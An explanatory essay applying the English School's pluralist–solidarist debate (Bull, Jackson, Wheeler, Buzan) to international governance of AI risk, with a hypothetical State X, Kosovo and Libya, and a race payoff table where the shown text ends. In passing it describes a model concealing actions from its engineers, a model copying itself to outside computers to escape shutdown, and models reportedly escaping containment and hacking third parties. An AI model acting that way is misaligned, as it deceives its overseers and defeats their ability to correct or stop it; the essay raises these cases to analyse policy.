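# Pluralist and solidarist international society and the management of AI risk

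## Coexistence or common enforcement: two views of international society

Members of the English School, a tradition in the study of international relations, hold that states can form a society even though no government stands above them. The school's best-known work is Hedley Bull's *The Anarchical Society* (1977). Since the 1960s, its members have disagreed about how much such a society can do. Pluralists think states share only the rules they need to live side by side. Solidarists think states can also hold common purposes and, in Bull's original sense of the term, act together to enforce the rules against a state that breaks them.

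The disagreement matters for AI because companies in two rival countries, the United States and China, build most of the leading models, and some of the harm those models could do would cross borders. When a government declines to restrain a dangerous project on its territory, other governments have to decide what they may ask of it and what they may do if it refuses. Bull died in 1985 and wrote nothing on this subject, and few scholars since have applied English School theory to it. Most claims about what the theory implies for AI are therefore inferred from how its theorists defined their terms.

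### Anarchy, system and society

In international relations, anarchy means that no government stands above states, not disorder as in everyday speech. A state cheated by another state has much less recourse than a customer cheated by a shop, who can go to a court that can call on the police. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and no world police force carries out its judgments. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto the resolution. In the end, each state depends on its own strength, its allies and other states' willingness to keep their word.

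Bull wanted to explain how order could exist under these conditions, and began by distinguishing an international system from an international society. States form a system when they have enough contact, and enough effect on one another's decisions, that each has to consider what the others will do. Two hostile armies watching each other across a river meet that description. States form a society when they also recognise some common interests, regard certain common rules as binding on them, and take part in common institutions.

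Bull illustrated the difference between an international system and an international society with Turkey, China, Japan, Korea and Siam. These states traded, fought and signed agreements with European powers, and so belonged to a European-dominated system well before they belonged to the European-dominated society. *Pluralism and International Society* (Keating, 2016) describes how late nineteenth-century Western governments imposed "standards of civilisation" on non-Western states and failed to see how far those states were already seeking recognition as members. Who writes the rules, and for whom, has been contentious in international society ever since.

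Bull used "institutions" to mean practices rather than organisations with a headquarters and a budget. Buzan (2004), in *The primary institutions of international society*, calls these primary institutions and describes them as durable practices that evolved more than they were designed, and that determine who counts as a player as well as how to play. Sovereignty and diplomacy are examples. The United Nations is a secondary institution, which states set up deliberately for a purpose. Buzan borrows an illustration from the philosopher John Searle to show how a practice can have force without machinery to enforce it. A wall keeps people out physically, but a row of markers on the ground can also keep them out as long as everyone concerned accepts what the markers mean.

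Borders mostly mark territory and do little to physically protect it. The large data centres where companies train AI models are usually within range of another state's missiles. Fear of retaliation protects them, and so does the acceptance by governments on both sides of a border that they have no right to interfere with what is on the other side.

### The rules of coexistence

Pluralists and solidarists agree that international society has a basic set of rules. The first is sovereignty, which means that each government has final authority inside its own territory and recognises the same authority in others. Non-intervention follows from this, since final authority would mean little if outsiders could force their way into a country's domestic affairs. States must also keep the treaties they choose to sign, unless they withdraw in the way the treaty allows. Diplomatic rules protect envoys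 so that governments can keep talking when they are close to war. Other rules limit the reasons for which states may fight and how they may do so. Under the United Nations Charter, a state may use force only to defend itself against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority.

A monarchy and a communist republic can follow all of these rules while each hopes the other will collapse. They count as rules of coexistence because they require states to leave one another room to act and to be predictable, without requiring them to share goals.

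*The English School in retrospect and prospect* (Wilson, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) lists sovereignty, diplomacy, international law, war and great power management as practices that sustain this kind of order. Although states have used war to break rules, it is included because they have also used it to uphold rules and to stop any one state from dominating the rest. Great power management is Bull's term for the order that the strongest states keep by restraining one another and directing others. It is the least egalitarian of these practices and is in tension with the idea that all sovereigns are equal.

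States break these rules when they spy, meddle in elections or, occasionally, invade. But a government that breaks a rule nearly always offers an excuse framed in terms of the rules, and Bull took this as evidence that governments regard the rules as binding even while they evade them.

### The case of State X

Suppose a company in State X is training a powerful new AI model in a data centre. Training means running enormous amounts of calculation over data until the model acquires its abilities. The company's engineers have found that an earlier version concealed some of its actions from them. Scientists in neighbouring countries fear that nobody will be able to control the finished model. State X has not attacked anyone or signed any treaty on AI. Its government replies to every inquiry that the project is a domestic matter.

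A pluralist would largely accept that reply. Other states may still ask for information, protest, propose a treaty, or offer State X money or technology if it stops. Each may refuse to sell it computer chips, since each controls its own trade, and each may strengthen its own networks and armed forces. If the model were later used to carry out an armed attack on a neighbour, the neighbour could defend itself. But the other states may not demand entry to the data centre as of right, or jointly force State X to halt the training on the ground that they judge it too dangerous.

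The reasons for this restraint lie in three ideas that Williams (2016), in *Pluralism, the English School and the Challenge of Normative Theory*, finds at the centre of the pluralist position: order rests on consensus among states, states differ deeply in their ethical outlook, and moral progress among them is fragile. Together, these ideas imply that a consensus among such different governments is easy to break, and that anyone who pushes it hard in a direction some of them reject may lose the order it already provides. With State X, a pluralist would worry about the precedent as much as this particular case. The neighbours may be right about this model, but a rule that allows outsiders to enter a country over a danger its government denies would also be available to outsiders who are mistaken, or who want to steal the technology. Keating notes that Bull urged caution for a related reason: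 solidarist schemes may not reflect a consensus among all the members of the society.

A solidarist would begin from the common purpose of keeping AI models under human control, since all states would suffer if one escaped. If states in general have agreed that nobody may train a model that escapes human control, the agreement entitles them to demand that State X open the data centre to inspectors. If it refuses, they may act together to make it comply, perhaps with trade sanctions at first and, in the extreme, with force. In doing so they act on behalf of the whole society, much as police officers act on behalf of a city. In principle, this applies whether State X is weak or strong.

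Either view can allow foreign inspectors. If State X signed a treaty admitting them, a pluralist would insist that it keep its word. The two views differ on whether State X may refuse such a treaty, and on what other states may do together if it cheats. The line between a state's own policy and common enforcement is not always clear. One state that stops selling chips to State X is managing its own trade, but if twenty states stop on the same day and promise to resume when State X gives way, they have begun to enforce something.

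Much recent writing uses "solidarism" in a milder sense. Wilson, Zhang and colleagues report that Barry Buzan applies the term to any move by states beyond coexistence into cooperation and convergence, and that by this measure international society already contains a great deal of it, for example in human rights and environmental protection. They also call the definition "arguably too encompassing", and the State X case supports their criticism. Suppose State X and its neighbours set up a joint programme for testing the safety of AI models, which any of them may leave at a month's notice. That would be cooperation, and it might be valuable, but State X could still leave and finish the training. Andrew Hurrell, another member of the school, distinguishes consensual from coercive solidarism, and some such distinction is necessary here. We can use "solidarism by consent" for common projects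 that states may join and leave freely, with no joint coercion of a state that refuses, and keep "solidarism" on its own for the older, more demanding meaning, which includes enforcement.

That older meaning comes from a 1966 essay in which Bull asked whether states agreed enough to enforce international law together. Williams traces both labels to this question and describes how solidarism later became an ethic that starts from the moral importance of every individual and defends human rights across borders. The main debate of the 1990s and 2000s was therefore about humanitarian intervention, the use of force to stop a government from abusing its own people. Nicholas Wheeler defended it as a legitimate exception to non-intervention, while Robert Jackson and James Mayall argued for prudence and against giving the society of states a common mission.

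State X resembles the 1966 question more than the later one. In a humanitarian crisis, the victims live inside the offending state and outsiders intervene on behalf of strangers, whereas the neighbours of State X fear for themselves. A pluralist who opposes foreign intervention in a civil war will find it harder to oppose intervention by states that expect the damage to reach their own cities. It is also possible to be a pluralist on some subjects and a solidarist on others. *Reconstructing the pluralist–solidarist debate* (Buzan, 2010) treats the two views as positions on a spectrum from a thin to a thick set of shared norms, rules and institutions. States could share very little in general and still agree to enforce a single prohibition, though whether they would is an empirical question.

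### Three risks and two powers

"Dangerous" has so far stood for several different things. Three risks matter most for relations between states.

The first, loss of control, occurs when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. For example, a company might order a model to shut down and find that it has already copied itself to rented computers in a dozen countries, where it keeps pursuing a goal nobody gave it.

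Criminals or terrorists can misuse a model even if it always follows instructions. For example, a capable model could guide a small group without the necessary training in biology through the steps of starting an epidemic.

A race between states can lead to war or to careless development. For example, two governments might each believe that the other is months away from a model that could find and disable their nuclear forces. One might cut its safety testing from six months to two weeks, while the other plans to bomb its rival's data centres before the work is finished. Neither government needs to be reckless by nature to act this way, since each is responding to what it fears from the other. One may be training its model mainly because the other is training one too.

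All three risks center on the United States and China. Companies in these two countries build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, so an agreement that left out either country would fail to cover many of the models it was supposed to govern. The two are also each other's main competitor, so any race would be chiefly between them. They are also the hardest states for others to coerce, because both have nuclear weapons, very large economies and a veto in the Security Council. The United States and China could perhaps put joint pressure on State X if it were a small country, as great powers have often done, but not if State X is one of them. Anyone who proposes enforcement in that case has to explain who would carry it out.

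The record of the United States and China on solidarist causes is not encouraging. Keating judges that the interventions and human rights campaigns after the Cold War largely reflected American dominance, and that dominant powers press such values on others while keeping the ability to reject them for themselves. Williams recounts that China, Russia and many post-colonial states resisted or sought to rewrite the "Responsibility to Protect", the 2001 doctrine that outsiders may step in when a government fails to protect its population. The two powers therefore have reasons to guard their sovereignty, and each has reasons to suspect that the other is pursuing its own interests when it proposes a common purpose.

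Does containing these risks need joint enforcement, or would the rules of coexistence and some voluntary cooperation be enough? Have rival great powers ever sustained joint enforcement, against other states or against themselves?

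## The argument over whether states can enforce common purposes

Bull set out the dispute in a 1966 essay, "The Grotian Conception of International Society". He doubted that states agreed enough to treat some wars as police work. He did not object to cooperation between rivals. He had already written a book on arms control and was working on the subject for the British government at the time.

Bull made his case by comparing two jurists, using Hugo Grotius to represent solidarism and Lassa Oppenheim to represent pluralism. Grotius, who was Dutch, published *On the Law of War and Peace* in 1625, during the Thirty Years War. Oppenheim, a German who had moved to England, published a textbook called *International Law* in 1905 and 1906. *Humanitarian responsibilities and interventionist claims in international society* (Bellamy, 2003) lists the three questions that Bull thought divided the two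 camps: the place of war in international society, the sources of law, and the status of individuals.

### Grotius and Oppenheim

Grotius held that a ruler could go to war only for a just cause, such as self-defence, the recovery of property or the punishment of a wrong. Kingsbury (1997) explains in *A Grotian Tradition of Theory and Practice?* that Grotius saw war as the extension of a lawsuit. A ruler with a grievance should go to court where one exists, and may fight where none does. One side in a war is therefore upholding the law and the other is breaking it. Oppenheim, by contrast, treated the decision to go to war as a sovereign's prerogative. The law he described governed how states fought, and applied equally to both sides whatever had started the war.

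This difference has consequences for states that are not fighting. Suppose the neighbours of State X go to war to stop its AI training. On Grotius's view, they are acting as police against a criminal, so a third country that keeps selling computer chips to State X is an accomplice. For Oppenheim, that country would be neutral and would only have to treat both sides alike. The difference also affects alliances, because on Grotius's view a state need not honour a promise to help an ally whose cause is unjust. Bull noticed that solidarists tended to disparage alliances altogether, and compared this to Rousseau's dislike of factions that come between the citizen and the general will.

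Grotius treated natural law as the primary source of law, meaning rules that anyone can work out by reason and that bind even a ruler who has never accepted them. Oppenheim recognized only rules to which states had consented, by treaty or by long custom. State X has signed nothing, so a lawyer who followed Oppenheim would find that it had broken no law on AI. Few modern solidarists rely on natural law to argue that State X is bound. They appeal instead to consensus, and hold that a rule accepted by nearly all states also binds the few that do not accept it.

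The two jurists also disagreed about whether individuals have rights and duties under international law. Oppenheim thought only states did. Grotius thought individuals did too, and he allowed a ruler to go to war on behalf of another ruler's mistreated subjects. But Kingsbury points out that Grotius denied those subjects any general right to resist even a tyrant, so a foreign ruler could fight a tyrant whose own subjects generally could not. Bellamy quotes Bull, writing in 1966, as finding little support for the view that international society had a right of humanitarian intervention, and still less for the view that particular states had one.

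Bull took care not to present Grotius as a modern thinker. Grotius had no doctrine that sovereigns are equal and no clear definition of a state, and he still used the language of a single Christian commonwealth. Bull's real opponents were twentieth-century "neo-Grotians", such as the lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht, who wanted to rebuild international law after the world wars. Their hopes inspired the League of Nations, the United Nations Charter and the Nuremberg trials. Bull thought they were moving international relations back towards the model of a single country with laws and police.

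According to Bellamy, Bull defined a solidarist society as one in which force is legitimate only as "an act of law enforcement". This includes defending a state against aggression and upholding the society's moral purposes, but not using force to change the law. A coalition that bombed a data centre to establish a new rule against dangerous AI training would fail this standard even if the rule were good.

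### Why Bull thought enforcement premature

Bull's objection has two parts, and it is possible to accept one without the other.

The first part of the argument is Bull's factual claim that states lack the agreement that policing depends on. Police can work in a city because most residents agree on what counts as a crime and on who the police are. Bull thought states could agree on minimum purposes, such as respecting one another's sovereignty, but when a war broke out they usually judged who was guilty by who their friends were. The Security Council did authorise the defence of South Korea in 1950, but only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings.

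The second part of Bull's argument is that acting as if the agreement existed does harm. He thought a failed attempt at enforcement could make things worse, because the rules of coexistence were built for a world in which states disagree about justice. If both sides in a war believe they are enforcing the law, neither has much reason to grant the other the protections due to a lawful enemy. If neutrality is treated as complicity, more countries get drawn in. And states that accept only innocent partners may lose the ones they need. In 1935 the League imposed sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia. The sanctions were too weak to save Ethiopia, but they helped to push Italy towards Germany when Britain and France wanted its help against Hitler.

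Something similar could happen with AI, though this is an inference, since Bull's essay is about war in general. Imagine that sixty states declare a limit on the size of AI training runs, and three of them destroy a data centre in a country that never accepted it. If nearly everyone sees this as policing, the limit becomes stronger. If a large minority sees it as an attack on a commercial rival, governments learn to bury their data centres and to suspect that any foreign engineer who asks about them is choosing targets. Even the modest exchange of safety information that was previously possible might stop.

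Bull called enforcement premature, which leaves open the possibility that states might one day agree enough to attempt it. By the time of *The Anarchical Society* (1977), according to Bellamy, he accepted that humanitarian intervention could be justified if an overwhelming majority of states agreed. He did not believe that lawyers could speed up such agreement by writing the law first. In his theory, international law states the principles on which an existing order rests but does not produce that order. Kingsbury finds his treatment of law "not probing", and I think this is where his argument is weakest. Treaties sometimes change what governments expect of one another, so a shared prohibition might help to create the agreement that Bull wanted to see first.

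### Pluralism as an ethical position

Robert Jackson, a Canadian political theorist, argued in *The Global Covenant* (2000) that pluralism is good in its own right, whereas Bull's essay could leave the impression that states settle for it until they can do better. In Jackson's view, a world of separate states lets different communities work out their own ways of living, and outsiders who want to improve a country by force are paternalists, much like the colonial officials who thought they were civilising their subjects. He wrote, in a passage that Bellamy quotes, that if one had to choose, the stability of international society, and above all the unity of the great powers, was "far more important than minority rights and humanitarian protections in Yugoslavia" or anywhere else.

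The pluralist case for non-intervention is partly humanitarian, though it sounds callous. A war between great powers would kill more people than almost any intervention could save. Pluralists add that sovereignty is often the only protection weak states have against strong ones, which can look after themselves without the rule.

Williams (2005), in *Pluralism, solidarism and the emergence of world society in English School theory*, starts from deeper disagreements, about what a good life is and even about the moral standing of human beings, which may be impossible to settle for everyone. He draws on David Blaney and Naeem Inayatullah, who describe the European state system as a "Westphalian deferral". After the religious wars of the seventeenth century, rulers left the question of who was right about God unsettled and agreed to let each state answer it within its own borders.

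Williams values the diversity that this arrangement was supposed to protect, but he thinks Bull and Jackson protect it badly. They assume that each way of life is contained within a state's borders, and that what happens there is no concern of outsiders. He observes that the index of Jackson's book has no entry for "globalisation" or "economics". He proposes a pluralism that could extend to a world society, in which individuals matter as well as states and moral differences need not follow borders. He later developed the idea in *Ethics, Diversity and World Politics* (2015), which a reviewer for E-International Relations describes as an attempt to revitalise pluralism.

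How far this defence applies to AI depends on the rule, though Williams was not writing about AI, so this is again an inference. The defence is strong against a treaty that tells every country which political or religious opinions its models may express, since people have always disagreed about such questions. It is much weaker against a rule that people must be able to shut a model down, because a government that has lost control of an AI system is not using it to pursue its own conception of the good life. Moral differences still matter, however, in deciding how much risk is too much. A poor country that expects AI to double its income might reasonably accept a danger to both itself and a rich country that the rich country would refuse.

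### The solidarist replies

R. J. Vincent, a student of Bull's generation of theorists, began by defending non-intervention, the subject of his 1974 book. He later compared international society, as pluralists see it, to an egg box that keeps states apart and cushions them. In *Human Rights and International Relations* (1986) he argued that separating and cushioning states was no longer enough. He thought states with very different values could still agree on a few basic rights, chiefly to security against violence and enough to eat, and that a government that failed to provide them lost some of its claim to be left alone.

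Vincent thus accepted the pluralists' point about diversity and looked for a rule compatible with it. He wanted to put a floor under the world's societies without putting a ceiling over them. His chief concern was hunger, and he did not offer his list of rights as a general licence for armed intervention. A rule against building AI systems that people cannot stop would be a floor in the same sense, since it would leave each country free to decide almost everything else about AI.

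Nicholas Wheeler was more willing to accept the use of force. In *Saving Strangers* (2000) he proposed four conditions for a legitimate humanitarian intervention: an emergency so grave that only outsiders can stop the killing, force as a last resort, proportionate means, and a good chance that the intervention would save more lives than it took. He did not require pure motives, because he thought the result counted for more. India invaded East Pakistan in 1971 and Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1978 largely for their own reasons, but both invasions ended mass killing.

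Wheeler concluded from these cases that the reasons states will accept for using force can change. India and Vietnam justified their interventions mainly as self-defence, because other governments did not recognise a humanitarian reason for war, and Vietnam was widely condemned. In April 1991 the Security Council passed Resolution 688, which treated Iraq's repression of its Kurds and the flight of refugees as a threat to international peace. American, British and French troops then set up a protected zone in northern Iraq, and the objections were muted. Many solidarists count this as the precedent for a new norm, but according to Bellamy, Wheeler thought the resolution provided only "meagre legal cover" for the operation.

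If Wheeler is right, Bull was partly wrong about the order of events. Governments may come to agree on a rule because some of them act on it and the others hear the justification and decide to accept it. Requiring full agreement first would then prevent it from ever forming. But nobody can be sure beforehand whether a particular intervention will build agreement or weaken what little exists.

Bull himself moved towards the solidarists before he died. Wheeler and Dunne (1996), in *Hedley Bull's pluralism of the intellect and solidarism of the will*, argue that he came to see his theory as only a partial escape from the realism of E. H. Carr, who had dismissed universal moral values as the interests of the powerful in disguise. Their title describes a man who wanted solidarism to be true but could not quite persuade himself that it was. In lectures he gave in 1983, Bull described states as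 local agents of a world common good, an idea hard to imagine in his 1966 essay. But according to a chapter on intervention published by E-International Relations, he still feared that enforcing rights before states agreed on their meaning and priority would do more harm than good.

### Kosovo and Libya

Humanitarian intervention has given both sides something close to a test, because since the 1990s states have repeatedly tried it.

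In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces from attacking the Albanian majority in the province of Kosovo. NATO did not seek authorisation from the Security Council, because Russia and China would have vetoed it. The bombing lasted 78 days. More than 800,000 people fled Kosovo, most of them after it started, but Yugoslavia then withdrew its forces and the great majority of the refugees went home. An independent international commission later called the war illegal but legitimate.

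Russia asked the Council to condemn the bombing and lost by twelve votes to three, which solidarists can cite in NATO's favour. Pluralists can reply that the three included Russia and China, and that declining to condemn an action is far from authorising it. NATO was acting for a group of like-minded states while claiming to act for all states. In 2014 Vladimir Putin cited Kosovo to justify Russia's annexation of Crimea. Russia would probably have annexed Crimea anyway, so I would not blame NATO for that, but pluralists worry about precedents being reused in this way.

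Libya looked much better at first. In March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's troops approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. Ten members voted in favour, none voted against, and Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstained. This was the first time the Council had authorised force to protect civilians against the wishes of a functioning government. NATO aircraft stopped the advance, then went on supporting the rebels until they captured and killed Gaddafi in October. Russia and China said that NATO had turned a mandate to protect people into one to overthrow a government. That same month they cast the first of many vetoes against resolutions on Syria.

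The intervention in Libya also did harm that bears more directly on dangerous technology. Gaddafi had given up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 and let foreign inspectors in. Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's government declared that Libya had been tricked into disarming. A government deciding whether to open its AI data centres to inspectors could likewise conclude that outsiders who enter for one agreed purpose may come back for another.

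Neither war settles the argument. Bellamy, writing before Libya, thought both sides could make a convincing case from what was said in Security Council debates and how other states had responded. I think Bull's second claim survives in a modest form. International society did not collapse after Kosovo or Libya, and Russia even helped negotiate the end of the Kosovo war. But the wars damaged what solidarists needed most, the willingness of suspicious great powers to authorise enforcement again.

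Both targets were also weak. A few months after the Kosovo war, Russia began a campaign in Chechnya that left the city of Grozny in ruins, and no government proposed to bomb Russia. One can defend that restraint on Wheeler's terms, because a war with Russia would have killed far more people than it saved. But the same reasoning would protect any nuclear-armed state training a dangerous AI model.

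AI may be a harder case for pluralists than humanitarian intervention was. Waiting for agreement in Rwanda in 1994 led to hundreds of thousands of deaths, but the society of states survived and could apply the lesson later. If people permanently lost control of a very capable AI system, they might not have that chance. Pluralists can answer that a nuclear war over a data centre would be just as final. Which danger is greater depends on how likely a loss of control is, and English School theory offers no way to estimate that.

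### Buzan's revision

The dispute so far has been about enforcement. Buzan (2004), in *From International to World Society?*, thought the term "solidarism" had become tied to too narrow a set of problems. Writers who base it on the moral claims of individuals discuss little besides human rights, and miss much of what states do together. States also pool their efforts in science, manage a shared economy and protect the ozone layer, and they can do all this without dissolving into a world community of individuals.

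Buzan separated several questions that Bull had treated as one: which values states share, how and why they share them, and who shares them. The shared values determine a society's place on his scale from pluralism to solidarism, and he suggests that this place is related to how its members interpret their institutions. For example, sovereignty can mean that a government may do as it likes at home, or that it must answer for dangers it creates abroad, and states can move from one meaning to the other without abolishing sovereignty.

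Why states follow shared rules is a separate question. Buzan distinguishes coercion, where a government obeys because somebody stronger will punish it otherwise, from calculation, where it expects to gain, and belief, where it thinks the rule is right. The communist states of Eastern Europe were far along the scale, with a shared economic system, military alliance and official ideology, but Soviet power held much of this together. After Mikhail Gorbachev made clear in 1989 that he would not send in the army, most of these arrangements were gone within two years. The ban on the slave trade now rests mainly on belief, since hardly any government would bring the trade back even if it could profit from it and nobody threatened to stop it.

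These differences affect how long an AI agreement would last. Suppose the United States and China both agree to keep their largest training runs below a certain amount of compute, the calculation used to train a model. If each complies because it fears losing a race, the limit will hold only while neither expects to win, and a breakthrough that put one of them a year ahead could quickly end it. If officials in both countries instead believe that larger runs are reckless, the agreement could survive the breakthrough. Until something like that happened, an outside observer would see the same compliance in both cases.

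Coercion in this scheme is broader than what Bull meant by enforcement. A great power that forces its allies to adopt its AI rules is coercing them, but it is not acting for the society of states or under a law that also binds it. Neither theorist classified AI agreements, but some that governments might plausibly make would fall into different categories under their definitions.

| Arrangement | By Buzan's measure | By Bull's 1966 measure |
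|---|---|---|
| Two rivals promise not to sabotage each other's data centres | Pluralist: a rule of coexistence | Pluralist |
| Many states adopt common safety limits and admit inspectors, but any may refuse or leave | Solidarist, held by calculation or belief | Unclear: a common purpose, but no joint enforcement |
| A great power makes its allies adopt its safety rules | Possibly solidarist, held by coercion | Not solidarist: one state's power, not the society's law |
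| States adopt common limits and jointly punish any state that breaks them | Solidarist | Solidarist |

The second row, which we have called solidarism by consent, is the kind of agreement diplomats most often propose. It is unclear how Bull would have judged it. A treaty on AI safety could be just the ordinary treaty-making that pluralists already accept. But its members would have a purpose beyond leaving one another alone, and Bull might have seen this as a first sign of the solidarity he was looking for.

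Whether rival great powers can practise solidarism over a dangerous technology such as AI depends on the definition. On Buzan's measure they clearly can, because they have joined many common projects and could join another. On Bull's it is doubtful, and those projects do little to settle the question, because states could leave most of them without anyone stopping them. I do not think either definition is wrong. But a reader who hears that "solidarist" cooperation on AI is realistic should ask which kind is meant, because Buzan's kind, which has the better record, would not stop a State X that refused to take part.

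### Four tests

Bull's original question can be made specific enough to check against history. If a group of states really treated a danger as a matter for collective law enforcement, four things should be visible, each drawn from a point disputed above.

Bull's first condition for enforcing a common purpose was that states agree on it, and in *The Anarchical Society* he required the agreement of an overwhelming majority. The intervention in Libya suggests that they must agree on the purpose itself and not only on the wording. Russia and China let through a resolution on protecting civilians, but it turned out that they and NATO had different ideas of what it permitted. Governments that all endorse "safe AI" might have the same problem, since some mean that people must be able to shut a model down and others mean that it must not criticise the ruling party.

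The states must also have opened their territory to inspection. The humanitarian debate rarely dwelt on this, because refugees and television crews carried evidence of massacres across borders. Bellamy does note that solidarists cite accepted methods of surveillance, by governments and private organisations, as part of their evidence for a real consensus on human rights. Dangerous AI training would not produce refugees, and from outside, a data centre training a forbidden model may look much like one serving an ordinary chatbot. Other states would therefore need access to the data centre, or reliable records from inside it, before they could enforce anything. The nearest precedent is the admission of arms inspectors.

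Enforcement also requires someone to decide whether a state has broken the rule, and the accused state must not be able to block that decision. Grotius compared war to a lawsuit, but he let the state bringing the suit judge its own case. Oppenheim avoided the problem by not asking whose cause was just. The United Nations Charter gave the decision to the Security Council, where a permanent member can use its veto to protect itself or its friends. NATO bypassed the Council over Kosovo and decided the case itself, which is why many governments that disliked Yugoslavia's conduct also disliked the precedent. With AI, the veto would shield the United States and China, the two countries whose compliance matters most.

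The last test is whether the states have coerced violators, including great powers. Sanctions on a small country may be enforcement, or they may only be great power management, with the strongest states exempt. How the states respond when a strong state breaks the rule shows which it is. The response to Russia's war in Chechnya fails this test, and so would an AI treaty whose penalties exempted the countries with the most capable models.

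An arrangement does not have to pass all four tests to be worth having. One with a real common purpose and thorough inspection, but no judge and no penalties, would be solidarism by consent. It could give each side early warning that the other was cheating. That might be enough to ease a race between two governments if both would prefer to slow down, but it would not be enough if one of them had decided to go ahead.

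## Which AI risks need more than rules of coexistence

Whether governments would prefer to slow down depends on what they fear and how much they fear it. Some AI dangers might require little more than a telephone line between capitals, while others may have no remedy except to stop a government that wants to go ahead. States might respond to a danger in four ways, from least to most demanding: they can warn one another of accidents, pass matching domestic laws with each government policing its own companies, accept limits that other states verify, and jointly coerce a state that refuses the limits or breaks them.

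Pluralists do not object to the first two steps, or to the third if every state concerned has agreed to it. Only joint coercion requires solidarism in Bull's sense. English School theorists have not sorted AI risks this way, so the sorting is an inference from their definitions.

### Total effort and the weakest participant

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods by whose contribution decides the outcome, which shows which problems need every country's help. These goods benefit every country if they benefit any, and one country's use of them doesn't leave less for the rest. Protecting the ozone layer depends on total effort, so states can succeed even if a few small countries do nothing. Eradicating polio, like smallpox before it, depends on the weakest participant, because a virus that survives in one country can spread back to all the others.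 Some goods need only one capable state. If the United States deflected an asteroid, everyone would be safe, including countries that had not helped.

When total effort matters, the main problem is free riding. Jonathan Anomaly (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?*, recounts Barrett's explanation of why the Montreal Protocol on ozone succeeded and the Kyoto Protocol on climate did not. Once enough countries had signed the Montreal Protocol, members restricted trade with those that stayed out. Kyoto bound only 38 rich countries, leaving more than 150 with no reason to act. Anomaly adds that cheap substitutes existed for the chemicals that destroy ozone, whereas clean energy was expensive, so the trade sanctions may explain less of Montreal's success.

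When the outcome depends on the weakest participant, one failure can undo everyone else's work. In disease control, that participant is usually a poor or collapsing state that needs vaccines and money more than punishment. Barrett therefore suggests that every country has an interest in the stability of the others.

Preventing a loss of control over AI also depends on the weakest participant, which here is the least careful of the few states whose companies can train frontier models. If only one of China and the United States adopted strict limits, the other would determine how safe everyone was. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use the term "unilateralist's curse" for situations in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. They also expect the number of capable actors to grow, because better algorithms will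 probably let people build very powerful systems on ordinary hardware in the long run. A survey they cite found that 72 projects in 37 countries were already working towards human-level AI in 2020.

The comparison with disease fails in one important respect, because a government that trains a forbidden model might gain a great deal, while no government gains by keeping polio. Barrett treats such problems in a separate chapter on mutual restraint, or "agreeing what states ought not to do".

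Safety research is different again, because one state's success could be enough for all. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state has an interest in its rival losing control of a very capable AI system, so a state that learned how to control such systems would have good reason to publish the method. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The likely problem is that states will do too little safety research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a joint Safety Project because states tend to underfund public goods. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that even this kind of cooperation carries risks. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could also make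 it a better weapon. But states can share research without coercing one another.

### Misuse, loss of control and racing

Misuse by criminals or terrorists mostly calls for matching domestic laws. A group that uses a model to start an epidemic first threatens the country where it lives, so each government has its own reasons to make companies build in safeguards. China already has mandatory registration and testing of models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which argues that China and the United States would both benefit from sharing tests and safeguards. Better methods may not be the main need. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but developers lacked incentives and accountability.

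However, domestic laws can do little about copies of a dangerous model that a company in another country has published for anyone to download. Preventing misuse then also depends on the country with the weakest laws. But that country is exposed to the same criminals as everyone else, so other governments can appeal to its own interest when they ask it to change its laws. They would have to consider coercion mainly if its government sheltered the developer anyway or found the criminals useful.

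Warnings could help in the early stages of a loss of control over an AI system. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, by which time a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires prompt notice of such accidents. Governments would have at least as much reason to want a warning if an AI system had copied itself onto computers in their countries. In 2026 the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, wrote of recent cases in which companies' internal models escaped containment and hacked third parties.

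A warning is useful only while people can still stop the system. Rendall and colleagues think that people could stop an AI system far more intelligent than its makers only before it reached that level. States would therefore have to cooperate before or during training. Matching laws might not be enough, even though a government that lost control of an AI system would be among its victims. A government might accept the danger because it feared falling behind, in which case verified limits could reassure it. Or it might not believe in the danger at all, and then other states would have to persuade or coerce it.

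Domestic law does least to solve the risk of racing, because each government is reacting to the other. Rendall and colleagues divide this risk into three dangers: a rival may get ahead, the competition may lead to war, and haste may lead to a loss of control. They regard the first two as new versions of old problems. AI makes them worse partly because it is hard to measure. Two governments can estimate how many missiles the other has, but they may disagree about whose AI is better, so both may expect to win a war.

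Rules of coexistence can reduce the danger of war, for example through hotlines and a promise not to interfere with nuclear command systems. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China would attack a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of conflict. Hotlines don't stop governments from rushing AI development, however. A government that wants more time for safety testing needs to know that its rival is also taking more time.

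### A race between two states

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a survey of the literature, found that researchers who write about AI races largely accept that competition undermines safety precautions, and disagree mainly about whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable. A small game, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how reasonable people can reach opposite answers.

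Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead. If there is a catastrophe, each state loses 100, no matter who caused it. The table shows the expected result for one state under two assumptions about the risk.

| What the two states do | Lower risk: 5% if one races, 8% if both do | Higher risk: 20% if one races, 25% if both do |
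|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the other holds back | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| It holds back, the other races | −10 − 5 = −15 | −10 − 20 = −30 |
| Both race | −8 | −25 |

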